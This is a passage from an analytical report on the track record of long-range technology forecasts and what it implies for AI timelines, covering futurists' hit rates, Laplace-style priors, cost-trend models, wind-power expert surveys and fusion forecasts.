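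Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so their hit rates can't show how well calibrated they were. Kahn and Wiener came close. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations, one could find responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90–95 of the hundred to happen, though they might have meant only that most had a good chance. He points to the next list in the book, which contains 25 "less likely" possibilities on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so if the less likely items went that high, the hundred very likely ones must have been higher still.

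Suppose they did mean 90% each time. With 45 of the hundred coming true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, against 0.25 for saying 50% throughout. (They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to square with a list of a hundred very likely innovations.)

The most serious omission is difficulty. Suppose Emma made these ten forecasts in 2000 about the world in 2020.

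| | Emma's forecast | Came true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computers will be faster than they are now | Yes |
| 2 | More people will use the internet than now | Yes |
| 3 | Most cars will still burn petrol or diesel | Yes |
| 4 | Nobody will have walked on Mars | Yes |
| 5 | People will still catch colds | Yes |
| 6 | Most people who cross the Atlantic will still fly | Yes |
| 7 | Most adults in rich countries will carry a phone with internet access | Yes |
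| 8 | Most new cars will drive themselves | No |
| 9 | Fusion power stations will supply homes with electricity | No |
| 10 | Robots will do most housework | No |

Emma got only one of her last four forecasts right. Her first six, which almost anyone would have made, brought her total to seven out of ten, which looks close to the military forecasters' result. Someone who expected present trends to continue and nothing dramatic to happen would have agreed with her first six forecasts, rejected the last four, and been right nine times. Frank attempts only questions like the last four and gets 40% of them right. His hit rate is much lower than Emma's, but he is more useful to anyone who wants to know what will change.

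To judge a forecaster's skill, a grader needs a baseline, such as what a simple trend or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time. Old collections of forecasts rarely have one. Mullins compared the forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser didn't find that comparison convincing. Albright's figures have no baseline, so 45% could be a good or poor result depending on how hard the forecasts were.

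A hit rate also doesn't count developments the forecaster failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than any uncertainty in their scores. A writer in 1990 who listed fifty technologies, all of which arrived, would have scored 100% even if she had left out the web.

Weak incentives may have made past forecasts less accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range studies usually had no plan to check their forecasts, and as far as he could tell, neither their authors nor their funders ever checked them. Forecasters who expect to be scored might take more care, so the past record may understate how accurate long-range forecasts can be.

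### Famous futurists

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Karnofsky's arguments about the long-run importance of AI by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future. He warned against looking only at people who became famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky then commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and owed their fame to their stories rather than to accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and graded those that looked at least thirty years ahead.

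Arb concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. His hit rates leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or as near misses. The last column below shows the hit rates with those predictions counted as misses.

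| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without these | Hit rate if these are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov made some strikingly accurate predictions for 2014, including that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground, and Clarke wrongly expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein was credited with a correct prediction for saying that nobody would invent time travel. He also made contradictory predictions about whether the common cold would be cured.

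Arb tried to account for difficulty by rating each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 48% right and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein only 6%. The raters knew what had happened and had to guess what seemed obvious decades ago. Still, the ratings suggest that Asimov and Clarke did not owe their results to easy predictions.

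*Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022) summarises an essay in which the programmer Dan Luu argued, against Karnofsky and Arb, that futurists have done quite badly overall and that this counts against current attempts to predict the distant future. Luu graded predictions strictly as written. Among the well-known futurists he examined with enough clear predictions to score, none got more than about 10% right.

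Karnofsky and Luu judge the inventor Ray Kurzweil's record very differently. Karnofsky cites volunteers who graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. For 2009, they gave about as many "true" or "weakly true" marks as "false" or "weakly false" ones. For 2019, the false marks outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky rates this record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu used a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, accepted no approximate matches and counted 7% as correct.

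Luu is right that near misses and vague successes make a record look better than it is. But treating every ambiguous prediction as a miss overcorrects, and it lowers the three writers' hit rates by only 3 to 10 percentage points. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from Luu's choice of futurists and his stricter standard for a clear prediction.

Karnofsky and Luu also apply different standards. Karnofsky asks whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless, and he considers a hit rate near 50% on bold predictions enough to show that it isn't. He treats overconfidence as a separate fault and blames it partly on the habits of the time. He adds that the three writers mostly made offhand guesses, whereas people who forecast transformative AI run surveys, write long reports and practise calibration. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if the forecaster made up the key number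 in her model.

Neither side offers much to someone who needs a date. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were difficult, dated and solely about technology. Eleven of those were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous. These 25 most resemble AI timelines, but they are too few to support a firm conclusion.

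Luu found better records among people with deep technical knowledge, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. But he picked these people from memory, knowing that they had done well, so their records are weak evidence that AI researchers' forecasts will be reliable. Wise looked at a much broader group and found no benefit from specific expertise.

### Why forecasts about computing did better

Forecasts about computing, which AI runs on, have the best record in all three gradings that separate computing from other fields. Albright's figure was 80%, and Fye found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Kott and Perconti's graders gave an average of 0.87 to forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare, and 0.65 to forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. If AI timelines shared this advantage,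 they would deserve more trust than long-range forecasts in general.

Albright attributes the advantage to steady trends. By 1967 computers had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, and forecasters could see that this would probably continue. Fye's data don't explain the advantage, and Kott and Perconti mention Albright's explanation but call the reasons "far from obvious". Still, Albright's explanation fits the successful forecasts well. Businesses already used computers in 1967, so a forecaster who expected prices to keep falling could conclude that many more businesses would buy them. Forecasters could predict cheap worldwide communication in much the same way. They had to be right about the trend, but could make these predictions without knowing how much computing power an office needed.

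HLMI is different because nobody knows what level of any trend would produce it. Suppose a forecaster knew for certain that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two years. HLMI would arrive in about twenty years if it needed a thousand times more than a dollar buys today, and in about forty if it needed a million times more. She would therefore face two decades of uncertainty despite knowing the trend perfectly, and if HLMI depended on a new idea instead, she couldn't use the trend to date it at all. In practice she would also have to allow for errors in the projected trend, which grow the further ahead she forecasts.

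AI researchers do measure trends closer to HLMI, such as scores on tests of reasoning or programming. Next year's scores may well be predictable from those trends, as the spread of computers once was from falling prices. But to predict a date for HLMI, a forecaster still has to say what score would amount to it, and no test has such a score. The good record in computing therefore supports forecasts of chips, costs and test results more than it supports forecasts of HLMI.

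Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive also requires predicting how much AI will change the economy, and past forecasters were worst at predicting effects of this kind. Wise found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself, and economic forecasts were the least accurate in Mullins's comparison. The three science-fiction writers show the same pattern. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right in 73% of his predictions about technology alone, but only 32% of those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. The corresponding figures were 51% and 40% for Clarke, and 41% and 19% for Heinlein.

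## What a few decades of history can support

A forecaster who distrusts expert opinion could use AI's own history instead, but that history is short and contains no undisputed success. Depending on how she counts the years and which past cases she compares AI with, she can use the same record to estimate a chance of less than 1% or more than 60% that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive in the next twenty years.

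### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising each day, and that before seeing any sunrises she considers every value of that chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* sunrises in a row, her probability for the next one should then be (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 4/5 after three sunrises.

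The same reasoning works for a run of failures. If people have tried something for *n* years without success, the chance that they fail again next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If they do, the chance that they also fail the year after is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When the forecaster multiplies *t* of these fractions together, almost everything cancels, and the chance of success within *t* years comes to

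*t*/(*n* + *t* + 1).

How long people have been trying to build HLMI depends on what counts as AI, and each possible starting date gives a different forecast.

| Start of the count | Years without success | Chance of HLMI within 20 years | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the research field | 70 | 22% | 2097 |
| 2012, deep learning at scale | 14 | 57% | 2041 |
| 2018, large language models | 8 | 69% | 2035 |

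Every row uses the same evidence, which is that nobody has built HLMI. The forecasts differ only because forecasters choose how many years of failure to count. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) describes the right start date as one before which failure reveals very little about the chance of success afterwards. Someone who counts from 1956 thinks the failure of 1960s programs is evidence about today's neural networks, while someone who counts from 2012 thinks the methods have changed too much for that. Both positions are reasonable, and we can't tell from the years of failure which is right.

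### Choosing the first year's chance

A well-known fault of Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone who applied it at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 would have been 91% sure of HLMI by 1966, and someone who started afresh in 2012 would have been just as sure of it by 2022. Research projects this ambitious hardly ever succeed so quickly. The result also depends arbitrarily on the unit of time. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% if the forecaster counts in years, 83% in two-year periods and 99% in months.

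This fault is why the start date matters so much. A forecaster who starts counting in 2012 begins with a guess that is far too high and has only fourteen failures to bring it down.

Davidson's repair is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. He was forecasting AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. If the first year's chance is 1/*N*, it falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures, and the chance of success within the next *t* years is

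*t*/(*N* + *n* + *t* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The table shows the chance of success in the next twenty years for other values.

| First year's chance | Counting from 1956 | From 2012 | From 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% | 57% | 69% |
| 1 in 50 | 14% | 24% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

At Davidson's preferred value of 1 in 300, the start date hardly matters. Someone who expected a long wait learns little from seventy years of failure, which lower her chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The same failures would lower an optimist's chance much more, for example from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. Davidson's arithmetic therefore gives little support to the argument that AGI can't be close because researchers have failed to build it for so long. A forecaster who puts the twenty-year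 chance at 2% must have thought the task extremely hard before anyone tried it.

Davidson also tried starting the count in 5000 BC, reasoning that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year counts equally, seven thousand years of failure reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to below a quarter of 1%. But ancient societies invented things much more slowly, so he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. All the years before 1956 together then counted for only about 140 to 220 modern ones. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, including them lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to about 3%.

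The forecast now depends mainly on the chance assigned to the first year. Lowering that chance from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the twenty-year probability from 14% to 2%. AI's history provides almost no evidence about which value is right, so the estimate has to come from the history of other things.

### Which past cases AI belongs with

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one to get a starting probability. AI belongs to many such classes. It is a research field's goal, it is software, and it may be a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy as electricity did. Building it also resembles, in some ways, solving a hard mathematical problem. Each class has its own success rate, and forecasters can't determine which class to use from the rates alone, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

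Davidson drew on several classes. The last column below puts his figures through the formula above, counting from 1956.

| Reference class | Evidence | First year's chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field is trying to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | At least 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300; optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | At least 0.6%; 5%; 14% |
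| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history | Below 1 in 130 | Below 9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long they stayed unsolved | About 1 in 170 | 8% |
| Hard computer-science problems | Invented figures, to illustrate the method | 1 in 61 | 13% |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, which AI Impacts collected. But Davidson considers them the least informative class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He considers research goals the most informative class, but his eleven examples all succeeded. A field that spent a century failing would not be on the list, so the typical wait is probably longer than 75 years. He allowed for this in his cautious estimate, but had no measured failure rate to work from. For technologies that transformed society, he concedes there may be no past case with an impact comparable to AGI's.

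A narrower reference class would contain cases more like AI, but fewer of them. The class that fits best contains only AI, and its success rate is what the forecaster is trying to estimate.

Davidson also checked his method against other projects. He supposed that research fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high chance of success every year, the world should expect several such breakthroughs per decade, which seems far too many. He expected fewer than 0.5 per decade, and took this as a reason to keep the first year's chance below 1 in 100. His preferred range was 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He called all the arguments behind it fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

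### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years may be the wrong unit to count, because the field did far more work in 2020 than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total AI research done so far as one attempt, which gives faster-growing fields more attempts per year. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, whereas the number of AI papers had recently been growing by about 11% a year. AI was therefore getting more attempts per year than a typical field, and Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

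Another variant counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system as an attempt. That amount had been growing very fast. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that by 2036 a dollar would buy a hundred times as much computation, and that the largest project would spend between $100 million and $100 billion. His central estimate rose to 15%.

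| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(All figures are for AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020.)

Davidson averaged over these methods, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100. He calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would drop to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

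The larger numbers depend on the assumption that research or computation is what brings AGI closer. They also depend on forecasts of how fast both will grow, so the method no longer relies on history alone.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy published academic reviews of the report. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern called it the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He suspected ten clever people would think of many relevant factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research. He also wanted the result expressed as a set of weighted probabilities instead of a single probability. Someone would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin she knows is fair and for a coin she knows nothing about, although she should be much more confident in the first figure.

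The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser similarly complained that a figure such as 7.3%, from the draft they read, was far too precise for such vague inputs. They suggested that the evidence might not justify any exact number. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the theory behind this view, which replaces exact probabilities with imprecise ones.)

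The economist Robin Hanson made a more damaging objection in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020). In Davidson's basic model, the chance of success is highest in the first year and then falls. If the true chance starts low, rises to a peak and falls again, the model will be most wrong about the earliest dates. Hanson would have trusted such a model more to estimate the date by which success has a 50% chance, but the report's main result was the probability of an early arrival.

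A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model, thought it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial". Researchers do build on each other's work, so years of research are not independent trials that each either produce AGI or don't.

Davidson had tested versions in which AGI requires several sequential steps. These gave very low chances in the early years, as Hanson's objection would suggest. But when he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, the annual chances after about fifty years were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This answers part of the objection. The results are this close because the model doesn't include how many steps remain, so the next step could always be the last. Someone who knew that three steps remained would get a much lower chance for the next few years.

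Davidson deliberately left this kind of information out. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports on the amount of research and computing, and on the fact that AGI had not arrived. She would not know that computers can now write essays and programs. He accepted that for some people, the most important evidence is how close AI has come to AGI.

An AI researcher who gives even odds of HLMI within twenty years can therefore accept a base rate of 5%, but she is claiming to have further evidence. A probability of 5% means odds of 19 to 1 against. To bring those to even, her evidence must be 19 times as likely if HLMI is less than twenty years away as it would be if HLMI were further off. If she starts from 15% instead, a factor of about six is enough. The historical record can't establish whether the abilities of current AI models are evidence that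 strong, which is a judgement about the technology that people consult experts to make.

### Forecasting from a measured trend

The record of AGI tells us little because each year shows only that it hasn't arrived yet. A measured trend gains a new data point every year, so even a short one can support a forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far such a trend can support one.

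They studied technologies such as solar panels, whose costs tend to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects, so if the cost jumps one year, later falls start from the higher level. A forecaster measures the average yearly change over the past *n* years and assumes that it will continue for the next *t* years.

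Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will hit the price in each of the *t* years. If one year's shock has variance *K*² (the average of its square), *t* independent shocks have variance *tK*². She will also have misjudged the average rate of change a little, because she estimated it from only *n* years, each with its own shock. That estimate has variance *K*²/*n*. The mistake repeats every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. The total variance of her error is

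*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*n*).

For a forecast twenty years ahead, the bracket is about 26 with seventy years of data and 60 with ten. A typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 1.5 times as large with ten years of data. With a *K* of 0.15, the value for solar panels, the forecast price would typically be off by a factor of about 2.1 with seventy years of data and 3.2 with ten.

This is a fairly modest increase for losing sixty years of data. Even an endless record would leave the bracket at 20, because nobody can predict future shocks. Misjudging the rate adds more error than those shocks only when the forecast covers more years than the record. For example, if someone uses ten years of AI test scores to forecast twenty years ahead, two-thirds of the error variance comes from misjudging the rate.

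Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, many industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For each one, they took a date in the past, measured the trend over the five yearly changes before it, and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. The model then fitted well at almost every horizon, although they had chosen the amount of carry-over to match the errors. When they used longer records, up to sixteen years, the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicted. Older data therefore improved the forecasts, which would not have happened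 if trends regularly broke down and started afresh. In forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but they had fewer cases at those horizons.

Their sample probably makes trends look more dependable than they are. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement over the whole period. One of those was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends to leave out.

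More information about a technology does not necessarily improve a forecast. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units produced so far instead of from the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they erred in the same direction and by similar amounts in the vast majority of cases. Agreement between them therefore gives a forecaster little extra reason for confidence.

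Farmer and Lafond think expert opinion is valuable but warn that experts may copy each other or have a financial interest in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and experts side by side, partly because forecasters can work out in advance how large a trend's error is likely to be.

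### Borrowing an older trend

AI's short history might matter less if its progress depends on something with a longer history, most obviously the price of computing. Davidson estimates that this price fell about a hundred-billion-fold between 1956 and 2020, or tenfold roughly every six years. Albright credited this kind of steady trend for the success of old forecasts about computing.

Such a trend allows quite precise forecasts. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell by about 40% a year over 38 years. A forecaster who extended that rate for another twenty years would predict a fall of about 22,000-fold. Their formula, with the carry-over included, gives a typical error of a factor of six, which is less than four years of progress at 40% a year.

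But she also needs to know how much computing is enough for HLMI, which is far more uncertain. Davidson considered two estimates from biology, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and took neither literally. A human brain might perform the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and the age of thirty. Repeating all of evolution, including the nervous systems of all the animals involved, might take about 10⁴¹. Training GPT-3 in 2020 used about a third of the lower amount, and larger models have almost certainly passed it since. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. At the historical rate, computing prices would take about a century to fall that far.

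Suppose the forecaster thinks each factor of ten between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ is equally likely to be the one that produces HLMI, and that the largest project can now afford 10²⁴. If budgets stay fixed, twenty years of falling prices would cover about 3.4 of the seventeen factors of ten, which gives HLMI a 20% chance. If she were sure that 10³⁰ would be enough, the range would span only six factors of ten and the chance would be 57%. Misjudging the price trend by four years' worth of progress would change the 20% by only about four percentage points.

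The real calculation is harder because budgets have been growing and better methods reduce the amount of computing needed. According to an OpenAI analysis that Davidson cites, reaching the same score on a popular image-recognition test took 44 times less computation after seven years of such improvements. It is also possible that no amount of computing will be enough without a new idea. A forecaster can't work out any of this from seventy years of computer prices, and so has to rely on someone's judgement of what HLMI requires.

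## How experts fared on other young technologies

Specialists forecast the progress of wind turbines, fusion reactors, quantum computers and driverless cars when these technologies were young, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The experts were mostly too pessimistic about costs and too optimistic about when a first working system would arrive. However, few of the cases are independent of each other, and for some technologies the experts erred in the opposite direction.

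### What wind power cost

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind specialists. At the time, the modern onshore industry was about 35 years old, and the first offshore wind farm had opened in Denmark 24 years earlier. The survey was an expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for numbers and probabilities in a set format. Each expert estimated what a unit of electricity from a typical project would cost, averaged over the project's life, at dates up to 2050. Experts gave a median cost, a low cost, and a high cost, and thought there was a 10% chance that the actual cost would fall below the low one and a 10% chance that it would rise above the high one.

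Five years later, Wiser, Rand and colleagues surveyed 140 experts and compared the first survey's forecasts with what had happened since (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, 2021). By published estimates, costs fell 28–36% onshore and 28–49% offshore between 2014 and 2019. Both falls were much larger than the median expert had expected even in her low-cost case, so she had given falls that large less than a 10% chance.

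Experts who worked in wind power weren't optimistic enough about it. Wiser and colleagues had worried about the opposite mistake, because people in the field may want the technology to succeed and so expect too much of it. People suspect AI researchers of the same bias.

Interest rates and steel prices fell, changes the experts had been told to ignore, but this accounts for only about 5% of the onshore cost. Governments also replaced fixed payments with auctions, and the experts may not have foreseen how hard developers would compete on price. The experts correctly picked turbine size as the most important source of savings, but turbines grew faster than they expected. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, turbines had grown 44–48% of the way to the sizes forecast for 2030.

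Extrapolating the past trend would have worked no better for onshore wind. The usual trend for such technologies is a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total amount ever built doubles. Onshore wind's long-run rate was 10–20%, but between 2014 and 2019 it was 35–46%. Those figures imply that total capacity grew by about three-quarters of a doubling, so at the old rate costs would have fallen by 8–15% (to between 0.9^0.75 and 0.8^0.75 of their starting level).

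The experts' forecasts of offshore wind costs were clearly more accurate than extrapolating the trend would have been. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so anyone who extrapolated would probably have predicted a further rise. The experts predicted a fall, though costs fell more steeply than they expected.

The experts who forecast onshore wind more accurately tended to understand whole projects or markets rather than single components, and to know several regions of the world. For offshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to belong to a group Wiser and colleagues had picked out beforehand as leading experts. The type of organisation an expert worked for made no difference. The more accurate experts also forecast lower costs and left a wider gap between their low and median cases.

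In the second survey, the experts forecast percentage falls in cost similar to those in the first, but from a much lower starting cost. Their median forecasts of 2050 costs were therefore 43–54% lower than those in the 2015 survey. For onshore wind, their forecasts implied a learning rate of about 13%, in line with the long-run trend and far below the rate of the previous five years. They treated the recent fall in costs as lasting but unlikely to be repeated, an approach broadly consistent with Farmer and Lafond's trend model.

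Wiser and colleagues acknowledge that five years is a short test for forecasts that run to 2050. Their survey of 163 people also provides less evidence than 163 independent forecasts would, because the same auctions and larger turbines made nearly all the respondents wrong.

### Experts against trends in six energy technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert and trend-based forecasts for more technologies. They took past expert elicitations and produced forecasts from the same starting years with four statistical models. Some continued the cost trend over time, and others related cost to the total amount built. They then compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

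*How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser. Electrolysers use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Not all six were young. Offshore wind was about twenty years old when the experts gave their forecasts, but engineers had been building one of the two kinds of electrolyser for about a century.

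The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, and the models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But the median forecasts from both experts and models were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which the experts hadn't anticipated and the historical data didn't reflect.

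This seems to contradict Wiser and colleagues, who saw no reason to think experts were less accurate than other methods on wind. Both findings can hold if experts and trend-based models differ mainly in the width of their ranges. The two can miss by about the same amount, but the models' ranges tend to be wider because they reflect past fluctuations. When Meng and colleagues forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier reviews also found experts seriously overconfident.

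Six technologies are too few to show that models always do better than experts. Meng, the lead researcher, warned against that generalization in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, one of the institutes involved. She also pointed out that some of the experts' ranges contained the actual cost.

Other comparisons have found errors in the same direction. Quartz reported that Ajay Gambhir of Imperial College London compared several forecasts of offshore wind costs from 2014 with the global average since then, and found that costs fell much faster than any had predicted. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic. These results overlap with those above, though, because they cover many of the same technologies in the same years.

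A forecaster may have too little data to measure a trend in a very young technology. She also has to decide how the trend works, for example whether factories in one country learn from those in another. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for electrolysers, different reasonable choices lead to very different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

One remedy is to ask experts about something they know better than future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much engineers must adapt them to each site. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When researchers tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. They already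 knew how those technologies had turned out, so the method still needs to be tested on future costs. It would also be hard to apply to HLMI, because there is no set of earlier machine intelligences whose arrival dates researchers could look up.

### Fusion power

Fusion reactors would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the sun. Physicists had been working on them for about 25 years when the US Energy Research and Development Administration published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan contained five paths, called Logics, to a demonstration reactor, each with its own funding level and date.

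| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary steady level | Perhaps never |
| II | Grows moderately; new projects wait for money | Early 21st century |
| III | Ample but limited | 1998 |
| IV | Money rarely holds up the work | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | Officials meet every reasonable request at once | Around 1990 |

The planners expected the work to cost about $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars. They gave several dates because other parts of government, including Congress, would decide how much the country wanted fusion and what it would pay.

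By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion since its programme began, less than a third of the 1976 estimate of roughly $36 billion in 1990 dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) explained that its priorities had changed along with energy and economic circumstances.

The 1998 date for a fusion reactor was conditional on funding that the programme did not get, so the forecast was never tested, although people often cite fusion as proof that experts promise too much. With the full budget, the planners might have had a reactor by 1998, or they might have discovered that $15 billion wasn't nearly enough. Delays at ITER, a large international fusion experiment in France, suggest that money was not the only obstacle. Its partners agreed in 2006 to build it and planned to start it up in 2016. They have spent many billions, and in 2024 they moved the start of research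 to 2034.

AI timelines that assume ever-larger computing budgets are conditional in the same way. If investors stop paying, a missed date will be weak evidence that the forecaster misunderstood the technology.

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 statements published between 1985 and 2022 about how far away fusion was, separating forecasts of a first plant to supply the grid from forecasts of a commercial one. According to curves they fitted to the data, the first plant was expected in 19.3 years as of thirty years before their article, 28.3 years as of twenty years before, 27.8 years as of ten years before, and 17.8 years at the time of writing. Counting from 2023, those figures imply arrival in about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date therefore moved almost two decades later in the first ten years and another decade later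 in the next ten, then did not change in the last ten.

The data are poor, as Takeda and colleagues partly acknowledge. They had no systematic way to find every forecast, and they counted jokes as forecasts. For example, they took a forecast of fifty years from a 2009 article that mentioned the "old joke" about fusion always being fifty years away. They took the same forecast from a 2011 book written partly to dispel that idea. They also fitted straight lines to the data and read them as slow progress towards fusion, but neither line's slope is statistically significant.

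Some of the individual statements are more useful. A 2005 history of the US programme gave 2025 as a target date for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 article described commercial fusion electricity as "probably still 10 years away". Both were too early. But the field also had realistic forecasters, and two articles were right. One said in 2000 that fusion was at least 25 years away, and the other said in 2006 that commercial fusion was at least 20 years away.

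A plasma physicist with sixty years in the field told Physics Today that fusion was ten years away when the research was ten years old, twenty years away when it was twenty years old, and so on. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same forecasts, because after *n* years of failure it puts the 50% date *n* + 1 years ahead. Someone who knew only the age of the field could therefore have made them. The physicist added that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft.

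No fusion power plant existed as of July 2026. No device had yet combined high performance with the long, repeatable operation that a plant needs, according to *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a report by the European Union's fusion agency, Fusion for Energy. Public and private developers are aiming for demonstrations in the 2030s and early 2040s, but many of their target dates have not been independently checked.

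### Quantum computers

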